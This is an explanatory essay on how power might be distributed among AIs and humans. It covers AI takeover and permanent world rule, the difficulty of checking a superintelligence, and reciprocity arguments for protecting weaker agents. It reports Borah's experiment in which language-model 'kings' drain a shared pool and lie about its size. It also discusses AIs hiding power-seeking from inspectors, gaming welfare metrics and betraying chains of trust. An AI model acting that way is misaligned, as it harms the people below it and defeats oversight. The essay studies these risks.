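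Security might not improve a ruler's character, even if nobody flattered the ruler. One reader of the debate argued that people often grow morally because hardship forces them to, and compared the ruler to a three-year-old who gets every wish. Another noted that many people who are physically safe still worry constantly about what others think of them. Herd replied that a ruler who wanted admiration could most easily earn it by improving people's lives.

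On weapons, cousin_it expects defence to improve along with attack, so that one person's AI could cure a virus made by another's. A reader objected that this assumes defence will win in every field, when a single exception could be fatal. cousin_it conceded that exceptions are possible but considered the danger from all-powerful rulers much more certain.

The debate is about human rulers, and only part of it applies to AI rulers. The argument about weapons applies because dangerous technology would need policing whoever was in charge. The point about fear also applies, since an AI with no possible rivals would have no reason to crush potential ones. The argument from empathy does not, because an AI would not have inherited human kindness or sadism, and centuries of reflection might leave it as indifferent as it began. Its reasons to be kind would have to come from elsewhere. Herd's estimate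 of 1 to 10 per cent is therefore no guide to the risk from an AI ruler.

### Why the order could last

No government has lasted even a hundredth of a million years. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI could make one last for millions of years, because it could remove the usual causes of a regime's fall:

| Cause | Past example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years | A world authority has no foreign enemies on Earth |
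| Ageing and death | New leaders changed course in the Soviet Union and China | AIs do not age, and copies survive accidents |
| New technology and ideas | The printing press helped to spread Protestantism | The ruler is too far ahead for an invention to help its rivals enough |
| Revolt | Soldiers launch or permit a coup | Loyal AIs replace soldiers and officials |

The causes probably differ in importance. Finnveden and colleagues cite one scholar who considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but they also cite an analysis suggesting that the average dictator would rule only four years longer without ageing. Revolt may matter more, because every past ruler has depended on people who could refuse to obey.

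An AI regime would also have to prevent its own goals from changing. It could store an exact copy of an early mind and consult it about hard decisions, reset its working AIs often, and let many slightly different copies vote. Voting corrects random drift but not a mistake that every copy shares. If new ideas threatened the regime's values, it could forbid some kinds of philosophy or stop technological progress altogether.

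Loyal AIs could watch everyone else. In 2022, it cost roughly $10 an hour to rent about as much computing power as a human brain is thought to use. At that price, a separate AI guard for each of eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's output. Finnveden and colleagues cite past declines in the price of computing of 6-fold to 300-fold per decade. A 300-fold decline would reduce the cost of the guards to about $2.3 trillion a year.

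Watching other AIs would be harder, because a guard may not understand what a more capable AI is doing. The regime might therefore have to ban any AI more capable than its own. Otherwise it could be fairly permissive. Finnveden and colleagues think it would mainly have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction and from escaping into space to found a rival power. It could allow free speech, because subjects who disliked the regime could not overthrow it, and it could even let them vote to change its policies.

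A regime with a 1 per cent chance of falling each year has an even chance of lasting 69 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, its yearly risk would have to be below about 7 in ten million. Finnveden and colleagues nonetheless think it more likely than not that a society could be made stable for a trillion years, unless it met an alien civilisation. They don't predict that anyone will do this, and they assume that the regime already dominates the world and can build AIs that reliably share its goals.

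If some arrangements are permanent once they begin, any society with a steady yearly chance of entering one will eventually do so. A society of equals with a 0.1 per cent chance each year of falling under a permanent ruler has a 63 per cent chance of doing so within a thousand years. Equals could avoid permanent rule only by making a takeover less and less likely over time, which would probably require some lasting form of enforcement.

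### Mistakes that nobody can correct

The features that would make such a regime last would also preserve its mistakes. When one country among many adopts a ruinous policy, others may overtake or invade it, its people may leave, and foreign successes may inspire reform. Bostrom observes that a bad singleton would have none of these correctives. A good one might maintain a variety of societies within itself to reduce the danger, but a bad one would have little reason to.

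A single authority can also fail all at once. An enemy that captured the leader would control everything below it, as in any chain of command. Finnveden and colleagues are unsure how much control a regime would need, mainly because they do not know whether a cyberattack could cause worldwide damage under centralised power that it could not cause in a more decentralised world.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines whether those below could correct the ruler. He imagines a superintelligence that sincerely tries to do its job and has limited authority, which human institutions must periodically renew and may legally suspend. He applies six tests to this arrangement: legitimacy, accountability, openness to correction, freedom from domination, limits on its scope, and resilience. Four reveal failures caused by the gap in ability itself. Better institutions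 might repair the failures in limits on scope and resilience, but Rost thinks political theory has no answer yet for those in legitimacy and freedom from domination.

His comparison with central banks shows why a superintelligence would be harder to check. A central bank may explain its reasoning poorly, but legislators can question its head and choose a replacement. These checks work separately because legislators, with economists' help, can judge the bank's performance for themselves. Nobody below a superintelligence could judge its work this way, so all the checks would weaken together. If three checks each miss 30 per cent of abuses, only 2.7 per cent escape all three when the checks are independent, but 30 per cent escape when all three depend on the same faulty judgement.

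Even a legal power to dismiss the ruler might be useless. Rost recalls Cincinnatus, who became dictator of Rome in 458 BC, won a war in sixteen days and then resigned. Roman dictators faced a six-month limit and belonged to a community that could punish them for ignoring it. A superintelligence able to defeat any attempt to remove it would step down only if it wanted to, or if its designers found a restraint it could not escape, which no one has yet demonstrated.

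A ruler that was good at first might also change. One participant in another online debate argued that the only real protection is the power to influence a ruler against its will, and that anyone with this power already shares in ruling. Finnveden and colleagues' methods for preserving goals offer a different protection, but they would preserve bad goals just as well. The three researchers suggest making an institution stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. Some mistakes could then be corrected, provided the ruler never came to want to ignore the votes.

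Rost notes that several superintelligences with different aims might check one another, which would change his results, especially those on resilience and domination. The superintelligences would be close enough in ability to judge each other's work, as legislators judge a central bank. But they would correct mistakes that harmed the people below them only if enough of them cared about those people.

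### Equal and lopsided power between states

Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about whether war is more likely when states are equal or when one is far ahead. In 1964 Kenneth Waltz argued that a world with two great powers is the most stable, because each knows who its main rival is and watches it closely, and neither depends much on allies. Deutsch and Singer argued in the same year that a larger number of powers makes war less likely, partly because each government must divide its attention, so that a state with four equally important rivals can give each only a quarter of it.

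After the Soviet Union collapsed, most scholars expected US dominance to be brief and prone to conflict. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that it would be durable and peaceful. No state could hope to challenge the leader, so the rivalry that had caused the largest wars would end, and the leader would have reason to manage security around the world. He thought the main danger was that the United States might withdraw.

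He expected American dominance to last, with no state matching the United States in any of the underlying elements of power for many decades, but China overtook it in manufacturing output around 2010. An AI ruler could avoid being overtaken if it prevented others from growing, which the United States did not do to China.

In *Unrest Assured*, Monteiro (2011) disputed the claim that a world with only one great power is peaceful. By then, the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended. Monteiro argued that weak states that defy the great power have no other great power to protect them, so they arm themselves or take risks, and the great power attacks them. If it withdraws from a region instead, the states there may fight one another.

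Wohlforth's argument is mainly about wars between great powers, while many of the wars Monteiro counts were between the leading state and much weaker ones, so both can be right. Lopsided power may bring peace among strong states and still leave weak ones open to attack. Similarly, an AI ruler could end war among large agents while attacking small ones that resisted.

People who debate AI draw opposite lessons from history. Some cite the years from about 1990 to 2015 as unusually peaceful under American dominance, although the Rwandan genocide happened in that period. Others cite the Mongol conquests and European colonialism, in which the stronger side used its advantage to conquer. No state in these cases could watch everyone or do without human soldiers, so these examples are better evidence about how an AI might win supreme power than about how it would rule afterwards.

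## Why stronger agents might protect weaker ones

Equality among AI agents would not make humans their equals, and a coalition that stops any AI from ruling the others may do nothing to protect anyone weaker. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) argued that ethics rests on a social contract that has gradually moved towards equality among humans. He thought intelligent machines could reverse this trend, because members of society would no longer have roughly equal intelligence.

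Human behaviour gives little reason to expect stronger agents to protect weaker ones. People mostly keep agreements with other people, who are about as strong as they are and can usually retaliate, but they have treated many other species as food, tools or obstacles. If superhuman agents behaved the same way, people would be unsafe in both an equal and a ranked society, so it matters whether those agents would have any reason to behave better.

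### Orangutans and voluntary exchange

Some people hope that AIs will join the system of exchange that humans already have. They describe civilisation as a network of people and institutions that make requests of one another, and point out that a voluntary deal leaves each party better off by its own standards. The network could take in new kinds of minds gradually, with checks and balances like those of the US Constitution, which sets institutions with different aims against one another. An AI that was one small player among many would need the others' services, so it would have an interest in upholding the rules.

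One critic replied that voluntary exchange has been great for humans but done nothing for orangutans. Orangutans can do things that people can't, yet they have no place in the human economy, and people cut down the forests they live in. The critic expected humans to end up in the orangutans' position.

The usual economic answer is comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is worse at everything can gain from trade by specialising in what they are least bad at. But the principle doesn't guarantee that the weaker party will earn enough to live on. Suppose a person's work is worth $10 a day to the AIs, and the land and energy that keep the person alive would earn $50 a day if used to run computers instead. The AIs would outbid the person for both, and the person would starve even though no one had broken a contract.

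People who already owned the land could live on the rent if the AIs respected their ownership, but they might still lose the land through bad bargains. The same critic noted that humans make systematic mistakes, so a much cleverer agent could offer them deals that they would accept and later regret. Preventing this would require a way to tell which deals are good for people, which is a large part of the alignment problem that voluntary exchange was supposed to avoid.

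Trade protects humans only if stronger agents choose to respect human property and not to exploit human mistakes. Among a thousand equal AIs, each has a reason to deal fairly with the other 999, because they can punish it, but it doesn't have the same reason to deal fairly with people.

### Inferiors and betters

A society with many ranks could give stronger agents a reason to protect weaker ones. An agent in the middle is stronger than some agents and weaker than others, so it would gain from a general rule that the strong must spare the weak. The idea is ancient, and Philosophy Bits' *Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your betters* takes its title from Seneca's letters to Lucilius. In the modern form, called vertical reciprocity, an agent treats weaker agents well out of self-interest, because it expects stronger agents to treat it the same way.

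Suppose that sparing a weaker agent costs c, and that with probability q the agent later meets a stronger one that rewards its restraint with a benefit worth B. Sparing the weaker agent pays if

q·B > c.

The agent gets the reward only if it meets a stronger agent that follows the rule and can find out how the weaker one behaved. If each of these three conditions has an even chance of being met, given the ones before it, q is 12.5 per cent and the reward must be worth more than eight times what the agent gives up by following the rule. A distant reward also counts for less. An agent that discounts the future by 1 per cent a year would value a reward due in 500 years at about 1/150 of its full value.

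However, an AI might give up very little by protecting weaker agents. If it controlled the whole solar system, leaving the Earth and its sunlight to humans would take less than a billionth of its energy. If a stronger agent could take everything the AI had, a q of more than one in a billion would be enough to make this worthwhile. But early on, the AI would have only the Earth's resources. If humans used a tenth of what it could otherwise have, q would have to exceed 10 per cent.

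Sparing humans could also mean losing more than land and energy. If it left a one-in-a-million chance that they would build a rival AI and destroy the first one, the expected loss from that risk would be a thousand times greater than the loss of the sunlight. When q is tiny, its sign also becomes uncertain. An unknown stronger agent might punish mercy to the weak, perhaps because it saw them as a danger, and nobody can say whether such an agent is less likely than a benevolent one.

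In a simple model of how a chain of agents might behave, each civilisation discovers a weaker one and is later discovered by a stronger one. A civilisation gets 3 points if it exploits its weaker neighbour, which then gets 0. If it is kind, both get 2. A civilisation in the middle of the chain therefore gets 3 + 0 = 3 points from its two encounters if everyone exploits, and 2 + 2 = 4 if everyone is kind. Being kind gives up 1 point for a chance to gain 2, so it is the better choice if that chance is above one half.

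Both patterns are equilibria, meaning that no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone. A single kind civilisation among exploiters gets only 2 + 0. The model therefore shows that universal kindness could last if most agents already practised it, but not how they would come to do so.

Even then, the rule needs careful wording. Suppose each civilisation is kind only to those who were kind to their own weaker neighbours. Civilisation B meets civilisation A, which has been cruel. If B punishes A by exploiting it, B gains 3 but has a record of exploitation, so the next civilisation will exploit B. B does better by sparing A, but then A's cruelty goes unpunished, and every other civilisation can expect the same treatment.

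The fix is to let agents exploit cruel agents without damaging their own reputations. Each agent must then know both what another agent did and whether the victim deserved it, which may depend on a long chain of earlier events. Strong agents would also profit from falsely accusing weak ones, since a guilty verdict would entitle them to the weak agents' resources. Humans would have trouble defending themselves even before honest judges, because an AI that applied the rule strictly could point to factory farms and conclude that it owed people nothing.

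### The agent with nobody above it

Vertical reciprocity has a more basic weakness. An agent that knows it is the strongest has nobody to fear, so its q is zero and it has no selfish reason to spare anyone. The second-strongest agent can foresee that the only agent above it will exploit it however it behaves, so it has no reason to be kind either. The third can foresee the second's behaviour, and so on down to the bottom. One agent's certainty that it is the strongest could therefore remove the protection of all the others, even in a society of a thousand ranks.

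One critic illustrated the problem with a story about lions and gazelles. A lion is told that it should spare gazelles because dragons may one day punish cruel lions. It sees no dragons, so it keeps eating gazelles. Some lions might believe in dragons anyway, but the others would eat better and raise more cubs.

The philosopher Caspar Oesterheld examined a version of this problem in which agents cooperate without rewards or punishments because they know that they think alike. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld explains it with a game for 20 people who cannot communicate. Each can either give $2 to every other player or take $5. Taking the money leaves a player $5 better off, whatever the others do. But each player ends up with only $5 if all 20 take the money, compared with $38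 if all 20 give.

Under standard game theory, each player should take the money. A superrational player notices that the others reason the same way and will probably make the same choice, so choosing to give is strong evidence that they are giving too. If the 20 players are exact copies of one another, the only likely results are that all give and get $38 each, or all take the money and get $5 each. Many decision theorists reject this reasoning because one player's choice does not cause the others to give.

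Oesterheld then arranges the players in a line, which he calls a donation ladder. Each can give $5 to the next player or keep $2, but none can do anything for the player before, so repeating the game would not create ordinary reciprocity. But a player who doesn't know their place in the line probably has someone before them, who is in the same position and thinks the same way. Choosing to give therefore suggests that the earlier player will give too, for a gain of $5, compared with $2 for keeping the money.

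If the players know their positions in line, the first has nobody to receive from and keeps the $2. The second works this out and does the same, and so does each player after that. Oesterheld remarks that player No. 42 refuses only because he thinks about the 41 players ahead of him. All the players would have agreed to give if they could have committed to it before learning their positions.

Ignorance of rank can therefore repair the rule, and the ladder allows a calculation of how much ignorance it takes. Let x be the chance that someone stands above the agent. Let r be how much more likely that other agent is to be kind if this one is kind, which Oesterheld uses as a measure of how closely their decisions are linked. Kindness then pays if

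x·r·B > c.

With B = $5, c = $2 and perfectly linked decisions (r = 1), a player should give if x is above 40 per cent. Even a line of two players who don't know their places meets this condition, since each has an even chance of being second. If each player is only 80 per cent likely to match the other's choice, r is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so x must be above 67 per cent.

The rule can fail even if the top agent isn't certain that it is first. In the second case, it stops giving once it puts the chance that it is first above one in three. The rule also depends on the agents below being unsure that the top agent has reached this point. If they are sure, they can begin the same chain of reasoning.

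### Could the strongest AI stay uncertain?

In a society of AIs on Earth, rank would be hard to hide, because computing power needs electricity, cooling and chips, and a leader could probably estimate its rivals' supplies. The leader's best remaining reason to doubt its rank is that someone much stronger may exist elsewhere. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) considers this likely. An infinite or very large universe would contain many advanced civilisations, and if our world is a computer simulation, whoever runs it has great power over everything inside. He calls these possible powers the cosmic host and suggests that they may have norms that a new superintelligence would be wise to respect.

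He also points out a general limit of vertical reciprocity. Some prudential reasons for good behaviour depend on particular kinds of uncertainty that a better-informed civilisation may no longer have. Humans might therefore be protected while the strongest AI was still exploring, and lose that protection once the AI had searched enough of the sky to consider itself safe.

*What can we say about the cosmic host* doubts that norms could work well over interstellar distances, because messages take years at least, promises are hard to verify, and civilisations with very different minds may not reason similarly enough for their choices to be linked. The essay also distinguishes norms, which persist because several parties expect one another to comply, from domination, where a rule holds only because one party can impose it with almost no effort. An AI that spared humans purely out of fear of a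 vastly stronger power would be obeying a threat, and would have no reason to continue if the threat disappeared.

Developers could try to give an AI the uncertainty it lacks. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes training AIs to hold a worldview, called "Simulation Theology", in which they live in a simulation and deceiving humans would be a poor strategy. The paper offers this worldview as a hypothesis to test and does not claim that it is true. But a highly capable AI might examine the belief and reject it. It might also discover that its developers had planted the belief to control it, which would give it a reason to doubt other things they had taught it.

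Agents could preserve uncertainty by hiding their strength from one another. In one of Oesterheld's examples, civilisations conceal themselves so that none can tell which is the most powerful. The leader of one civilisation learns of a primitive neighbour that still suffers from curable diseases, and advisers recommend destroying the neighbour for its resources. If the leader thinks that stronger civilisations may be facing the same decision, the leader has good reason to ignore the advice.

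But concealment conflicts with another safeguard. Weaker agents can unite against a leader only if they notice its growth in time, which would be much harder if every agent hid its strength. Publishing everyone's strength would be best for coalitions, but it would also show the strongest agent that it is the strongest, and vertical reciprocity works best if that agent never finds out.

An agent could also adopt what decision theorists call an updateless policy. It would follow the rule it would have wanted every agent in its situation to follow before any of them knew their ranks, even after learning that it was at the top. This would prevent the unravelling from starting. An agent that already knows its rank has little selfish reason to adopt such a policy, so designers would probably have to build it in from the start.

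### Whom the rule would cover

Strong AIs might accept the rule but agree to protect only those above a certain level of intelligence, which could leave humans out. The usual reply is that still stronger AIs could then draw their own line higher up, so anyone who excludes others risks being excluded. Oesterheld similarly warns that if an agent looks for exceptions that benefit it, that is evidence that others who think like it will do the same.

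But he accepts one exception. Superrational agents can safely refuse to help those who don't cooperate superrationally, because every agent that follows the rule knows the exception will never apply to it. Most humans have never heard of superrationality and don't treat weaker creatures as the rule requires. A society of AIs that applied this exception consistently could therefore protect every AI, down to the lowest rank, and offer humans nothing.

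Oesterheld himself thinks superrationality matters little between agents on Earth, because they usually have better evidence about how others will behave than their own decisions provide. AIs may be different if many of them run on the same software, since their decisions would be more closely linked than those of any two people. This link would help the AIs cooperate with one another but do less for humans, whose thinking would be much less like theirs.

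### Useful allies and small gaps

Weak agents may also survive because stronger ones need their help. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that humanity could keep some influence among many superintelligences by joining a coalition, as small states do in international politics. This could work even if most of the superintelligences did not share human values.

A weak agent can be a valuable ally when the stronger agents are closely matched. Suppose two blocs of AIs have powers of 50 and 49, humans have a power of 2, and allies' powers add. Any two of the three can defeat the third, so both blocs have reason to seek the humans' support. If the blocs instead have powers of 60 and 39, the larger can defeat everyone else combined, so the humans' help can't change the outcome. A single ruler would also have no need for allies.

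The number of AIs matters as well as the balance of power between them. Among a thousand equals, an agent looking for support would usually gain more by recruiting another AI than the whole human race. Humans would be most useful as allies in the early years, when they still controlled power stations, factories and the law. This could also endanger them, because a bloc that could not win them over might attack them to keep them from joining the other side.

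Small differences between neighbouring ranks offer another kind of protection. Stuart Armstrong proposed a chain of AIs between humans and a superintelligence, in which each member trusts the AI just above it. A person might not know whether to trust a superintelligence but could judge an AI slightly cleverer than a person. That AI could judge the next, and so on up the chain, so no member would have to evaluate an AI far above its own level.

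Small gaps in power could also make real norms possible. Neighbouring agents might be close enough in power to help or harm each other, even if the weakest and strongest were not. Humans would then have a workable relationship with the AI just above them, and that AI would have one with the AI above it.

Mistaken judgements compound along the chain, as errors do when orders pass down a chain of command, so adding links helps only if it lowers the error rate at each link fast enough. With 50 links and a 1 per cent error rate at each, the chance that every judgement is right is 61 per cent. Halving the gaps requires 100 links. If this only halves the error rate at each link, to 0.5 per cent, the chance is still 61 per cent. If it cuts the error rate to a quarter, or 0.25 per cent, the chance rises to 78 per cent.

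These figures depend on each AI reporting honestly to the one below. An AI in the middle might do better by siding with the stronger agent above it, especially if that agent offered it a share of what they could take from the lower ranks. A single dishonest AI could then make a chain that humans trusted fail, and the people at the bottom might have no way to find out which AI it was.

### The cheapest possible garden

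Competition could wear away all of these protections. As plex argued in the discussion of the Culture, Minds that devote fewer resources to humans would outcompete those that devote more, unless a united top level stopped them. plex applies the same reasoning to decisions. An AI that consults people before acting will be slower than one that doesn't, so human influence would shrink even if nobody set out to remove it.

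How quickly this happens depends on what kind of care the weak receive. Suppose two AIs start out the same size, and one reinvests everything and doubles in size every year. If the other permanently devotes 1 per cent of its resources to humans, the selfish AI will be twice as large as the other after 100 years. If the share is 10 per cent, it will be about a thousand times as large.

The selfish AI gains a much smaller advantage if the generous AI sets aside a fixed reserve for humans. If the generous AI gives them 1 per cent of its original resources and never adds more, the selfish AI ends up only about 1 per cent larger, however long they both grow, because the reserve soon becomes a negligible fraction of the total. plex's argument is therefore strong against an AI that keeps sharing its growing wealth, but much weaker against one that leaves humans a small, permanent territory.

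Even a 1 per cent advantage could matter if large agents grow proportionally faster than small ones, or if the AIs stop growing and fight over a fixed supply of resources. Supporters of vertical reciprocity partly accept this. They suggest that kind AIs should at first keep weaker civilisations safe on small "islands" and, to avoid being overtaken by selfish rivals, spend nearly everything else on growth and defence.

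People might still live badly in a small territory. If other AIs reward agents for protecting humans, competition favours the agents that pass whatever test is used with the fewest resources, and the people they keep alive may be neither free nor happy. Tang suggested continuously and publicly measuring what happens to human communities, so that AIs could not gain by departing from people's wishes. plex thought this might keep people safe alongside considerably more capable AIs, but might not gain them much time, because AI abilities could be growing exponentially. A sufficiently capable AI could still learn to score well while harming people in ways nobody had thought to measure.

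Superrational agents would have less reason to cheat. Oesterheld points out that the benefit to such an agent comes from the decisions of others who think as it does, so an agent that provides only a token garden for weaker agents has evidence that stronger agents will do the same for it. Only a sincere effort is evidence that others will make one too. This is an important advantage over ordinary rewards, which depend on what an observer can see, but it applies only to agents who accept superrational reasoning.

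plex also thinks it costs much more to detect an agent that has begun to pursue power than it costs the agent to conceal it. If so, AIs that wanted to enforce good treatment of humans would have to spend heavily on inspection, and this would put them at a further disadvantage against those that didn't.

### Values built in by training

An agent that cares about weaker ones for their own sake needs no reward for protecting them. Its care would not depend on q, so it could continue to care even if it discovered that nobody stronger exists. Hibbard saw this as the main reason for hope, because humans have to accept the competitive motives that evolution gave them but can design the motives of machines. He called for a broad political movement for regulating those motives in a way that preserves the trend towards equality.

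Bostrom wants designers to make any superintelligence a "good cosmic citizen", which cooperates with others and doesn't insist on having its own way. He compares it to a passenger in a train's sleeping compartment where everyone else has asked to keep the window open. The passenger may have a moral reason to respect their wishes, even if strong enough to shut it. A superintelligence with this attitude would restrain itself among weaker agents as well as stronger ones.

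The attitude would not automatically favour humans, though. Bostrom warns against caring only about the human species or insisting that human norms prevail. He also leaves open how a larger order would weigh different interests, mentioning votes by person, by civilisation or by unit of energy as possibilities. If votes were allocated by energy, humans would have almost no say.

Trained values have an advantage over a planted belief in stronger agents, because new facts about the universe cannot refute them. Those values can still change as an AI learns or rebuilds itself, and competition would favour AIs whose concern for others had weakened. Hibbard proposes regulation, recognising that good motives in some machines would not be enough. In a society of equals, AIs with good values would have to act together to restrain the others, while in a hierarchy the values of the top agents would matter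 far more than anyone else's.

### Four agents and a shared pool

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (May 2026), Borah tested what language models do when one agent gains power over the rest. Four agents shared a pool of $120 and had up to 12 rounds in which to take money from it. After each round, whatever remained doubled, up to a maximum of $120. If less than $12 remained, the pool collapsed and the game ended. The agents could therefore take $15 each in every round without shrinking the pool.

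An agent's payoff in each round was a third of what it took plus a quarter of what remained. Taking another $3 earned an agent $1 but reduced everyone's share of the remainder by 75 cents, so the agent gained 25 cents overall and each of the others lost 75 cents. Taking more was therefore profitable in the short run, though it ruined everyone eventually.

Borah compared four versions, adapted from an earlier experiment with human players. All four agents in a game ran on the same model.

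- **Equals.** All four chose at the same time and could take up to $30 each.
- **Boss.** Three workers chose first. The boss saw what they had taken and then chose, with the same $30 limit.
- **King.** Three peasants chose first, and the king could then take everything that was left.
- **King who can lie.** The king also announced the size of the pool beforehand, and the peasants had no other way of knowing it.

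The table gives the share of five runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds, for six of the eleven models Borah tested.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

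On average, survival rates among these six models fell by 53 per cent with a boss, 77 per cent with a king and 87 per cent with a king who could lie. The boss had no right to take more than anyone else, but moving last and seeing the others' choices was enough to end cooperation in many runs. Across all eleven models, pools collapsed sooner when the dominant agent took a larger share of what the others had left, with a correlation of −0.86.

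Many of the kings also harmed themselves. If the peasants take $15 each, a king that takes the remaining $75 earns $25 and ends the game. A king that takes only $15 earns $20 and can repeat this each round, for a total of $240 over 12 rounds. With GPT-4o-mini, the king took 96 per cent of the remaining pool on average, and the game never lasted beyond the first round. A king that planned ahead would have preserved the pool out of self-interest. These failures therefore show poor judgement as well as a willingness to exploit others, and superhuman agents might have better judgement.

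The experiment fairly tests unequal power without the protections that a larger society might have. The king had nobody above it, so vertical reciprocity gave it no reason for restraint. The peasants could not punish it, leave or ally with a rival king. Each version was also run only five times, and the models are no longer the strongest available. GPT-4o's perfect record under an honest king shows that unequal power did not make collapse inevitable, even among these models.

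Even a far-sighted king would have no reason to preserve the pool in the last round. In the GPT-4o and o3 runs that Borah shows, the pool lasted to the end, but the kings took very little at first and then a large share in round 12, when the peasants' cooperation could no longer benefit them.

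## Agents made of smaller agents

In the shared-pool game, the king and the peasants were separate agents, so the king could ruin the peasants and still be better off for a round. Strong and weak agents might cooperate better as parts of one larger agent, as cells are parts of an animal, because harming the parts would then weaken the whole. The parts' safety would depend on who sets the larger agent's goals and whether it could function without them.

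### One theory for every level

In *Hierarchical Agency*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit argues that nobody yet has a good mathematical theory of agents composed of other agents. He calls the whole a superagent and its parts subagents. He counts a collection as an agent if assuming that it has beliefs and goals helps people predict its behaviour, a test he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A corporation usually passes, but a crowd in a shopping mall probably doesn't, because its members are easier to predict one by one. Kulveit is interested in systems where both the whole and its parts pass, though he says he can't yet explain what makes some collections into agents.

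Kulveit wants every level of the theory to be the same type of mathematical object. A theory in which agents vote to produce a contract would not meet this requirement, because a contract is not an agent and can't join with others to form something larger. With a single type, a result about a firm and its employees would also apply to a federation of firms, or to the conflicting drives inside one mind. He also wants the theory to describe conflict between levels, such as when a corporation tries to make its employees more loyal for its own purposes, or when a superagent gains agency by reducing the agency of its parts. He hopes it could eventually define what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts.

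An agent made of smaller agents need not be more powerful than its members. Kulveit gives the example of a university's Tea Appreciation Society, which has only a little agency of its own. A federation of a thousand AIs could be just as weak if its members kept most of their resources and could leave. A society of nested agents can therefore be either a society of equals or a steep hierarchy.

One commenter thinks that a human mind is a poor example of a composite agent, and that the idea is far more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. Others doubt that one theory of composite agents can fit every level. The parts of an animal survive or die together, so evolution gave them strong reasons to cooperate, while the members of a community can prosper at one another's expense. If cooperation depends on shared fate, a theory that treats all levels alike could miss the main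 reason some composite agents hold together and others don't.

### Ten slices of cake

Richard Ngo is looking for a similar theory, which he calls coalitional agency. He regards every agent as a coalition of subagents that both cooperate and compete, and each subagent as a coalition in its turn. He starts from the standard account of how agents merge. If Alice and Bob each maximise expected utility, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies, under assumptions that look reasonable, that their merged agent must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities:

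U = w_A·U_A + w_B·U_B.

Suppose Alice and Bob have ten slices of cake to divide, and each values every slice equally, however many they already have. A slice adds w_A·v_A to the total if Alice gets it and w_B·v_B if Bob does, where v_A and v_B are what a slice is worth to each. The larger product is the same for all ten slices, so maximizing the total gives one person the whole cake. If both value a slice at 1 and the weights are 0.51 and 0.49, giving everything to Alice scores 5.1 and an even split scores 5.0. With equal weights, every division scores 5, and the slightest outside incentive could lead to one person getting the whole cake.

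Alice and Bob could toss a coin for the cake, but the loser would have a strong reason to break the agreement. They might want the merged agent to value fairness between them, but a weighted sum of their utilities can't represent that. Ngo concludes that merging into a single maximiser is too inflexible, and risky for agents that can't foresee every situation the merged agent will face.

Commenters replied that the loser may still have made a good bargain. Suppose that Alice and Bob each own a bag of flour and like different cakes. A bag will make 12 slices of one cake or 10 of the other, but they don't yet know which cake will yield 12, and the two cases are equally likely. Alone, each expects 11 slices. A merged agent that weighted their preferences equally would use both bags for whichever cake made more slices, so each would have an even chance of getting 24 slices or none, which averages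 12. Two agents that cared only about the average would therefore merge.

The extreme result also depends on assuming that the tenth slice is worth as much as the first. If each person's utility is instead the logarithm of the number of slices they get, the merged agent divides the cake in proportion to the weights, so weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give one person six slices and the other four.

Ngo accepted these points but thought the bargain fails in less ideal conditions. In the flour example, once the facts are known, the loser gets nothing but would have had 10 slices without the bargain. Another commenter argued that two AIs would want a merger in which neither could do better without the other doing worse, and that a weighted sum achieves this. Ngo compared the situation to a marriage. The most efficient arrangement might be for one spouse to make every decision and take full account of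 the other's wishes, but few people would trust a spouse with that power. So each spouse keeps some control and accepts that their decisions will sometimes clash, as countries accept the inefficiency of democracy.

### Rules that reward honesty

A weighted sum also gives the members a reason to lie. If Bob can persuade the merged agent that he values a slice twice as much as he does, he gets the cake. Ngo therefore wants merging agents to agree on a procedure in which each does best by being honest. The classic example is "I cut, you choose". Alice has reason to cut the cake evenly because Bob will take the piece he prefers, and neither has to trust what the other says.

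For larger coalitions, he suggests a different procedure for each kind of decision. Members could bet on what will happen, so that those with better information profit by revealing it. They could bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect its reward, which would discourage them from exaggerating the plan's worth. They could settle disagreements about values by drawing one member's vote at random. Only the drawn vote counts, so nobody gains by naming anything except their true favourite.

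Such rules can disadvantage weak members even if no one cheats. Ngo cites a model by Andrew Critch in which merging agents bet their influence on their disagreements about the future, and those that predict correctly gain power. Humans who merged with superhuman agents on these terms would probably lose most of the bets, and so lose influence.

AIs might instead prove their values to each other. One commenter described how two AIs could jointly supervise the construction of a replacement for one of them, check that it has the agreed program, and give it the old AI's resources. Ngo objected that this helps only if the goals are written explicitly in the program, and a neural network's goals are very hard to read. An agent could also rebuild itself beforehand to be truly furious if it got no cake, and so bargain for a larger share. The commenter thought a superintelligence could work out another's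 original values from its history, but Ngo doubted it because the other agent would use just as much intelligence to deceive.

The commenter's larger worry was that agents with simple, explicit goals can merge most easily, so humans and AIs that share human values might feel forced to simplify their goals to join the winning coalition. Ngo found several parallels. Companies can merge because they have a fairly clear goal, shareholder value. Royal marriages could unite countries such as Spain because the rulers' interests stood in for everyone else's. If a small council were to decide the future of AI, a dictator could easily trade a country's support for a personal seat on it, while a democracy would hesitate to give its current leader so much power.

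### Which mergers benefit every member

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, worked out a mathematical theory of when merging benefits everyone. It describes an agent by the probability it gives to each possible outcome, with high probabilities for the outcomes it favours. The agent's satisfaction with an outcome is the logarithm of that probability. A group combines its members' probabilities by multiplying them:

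P(o) = (1/Z) · Π P_i(o)^β_i.

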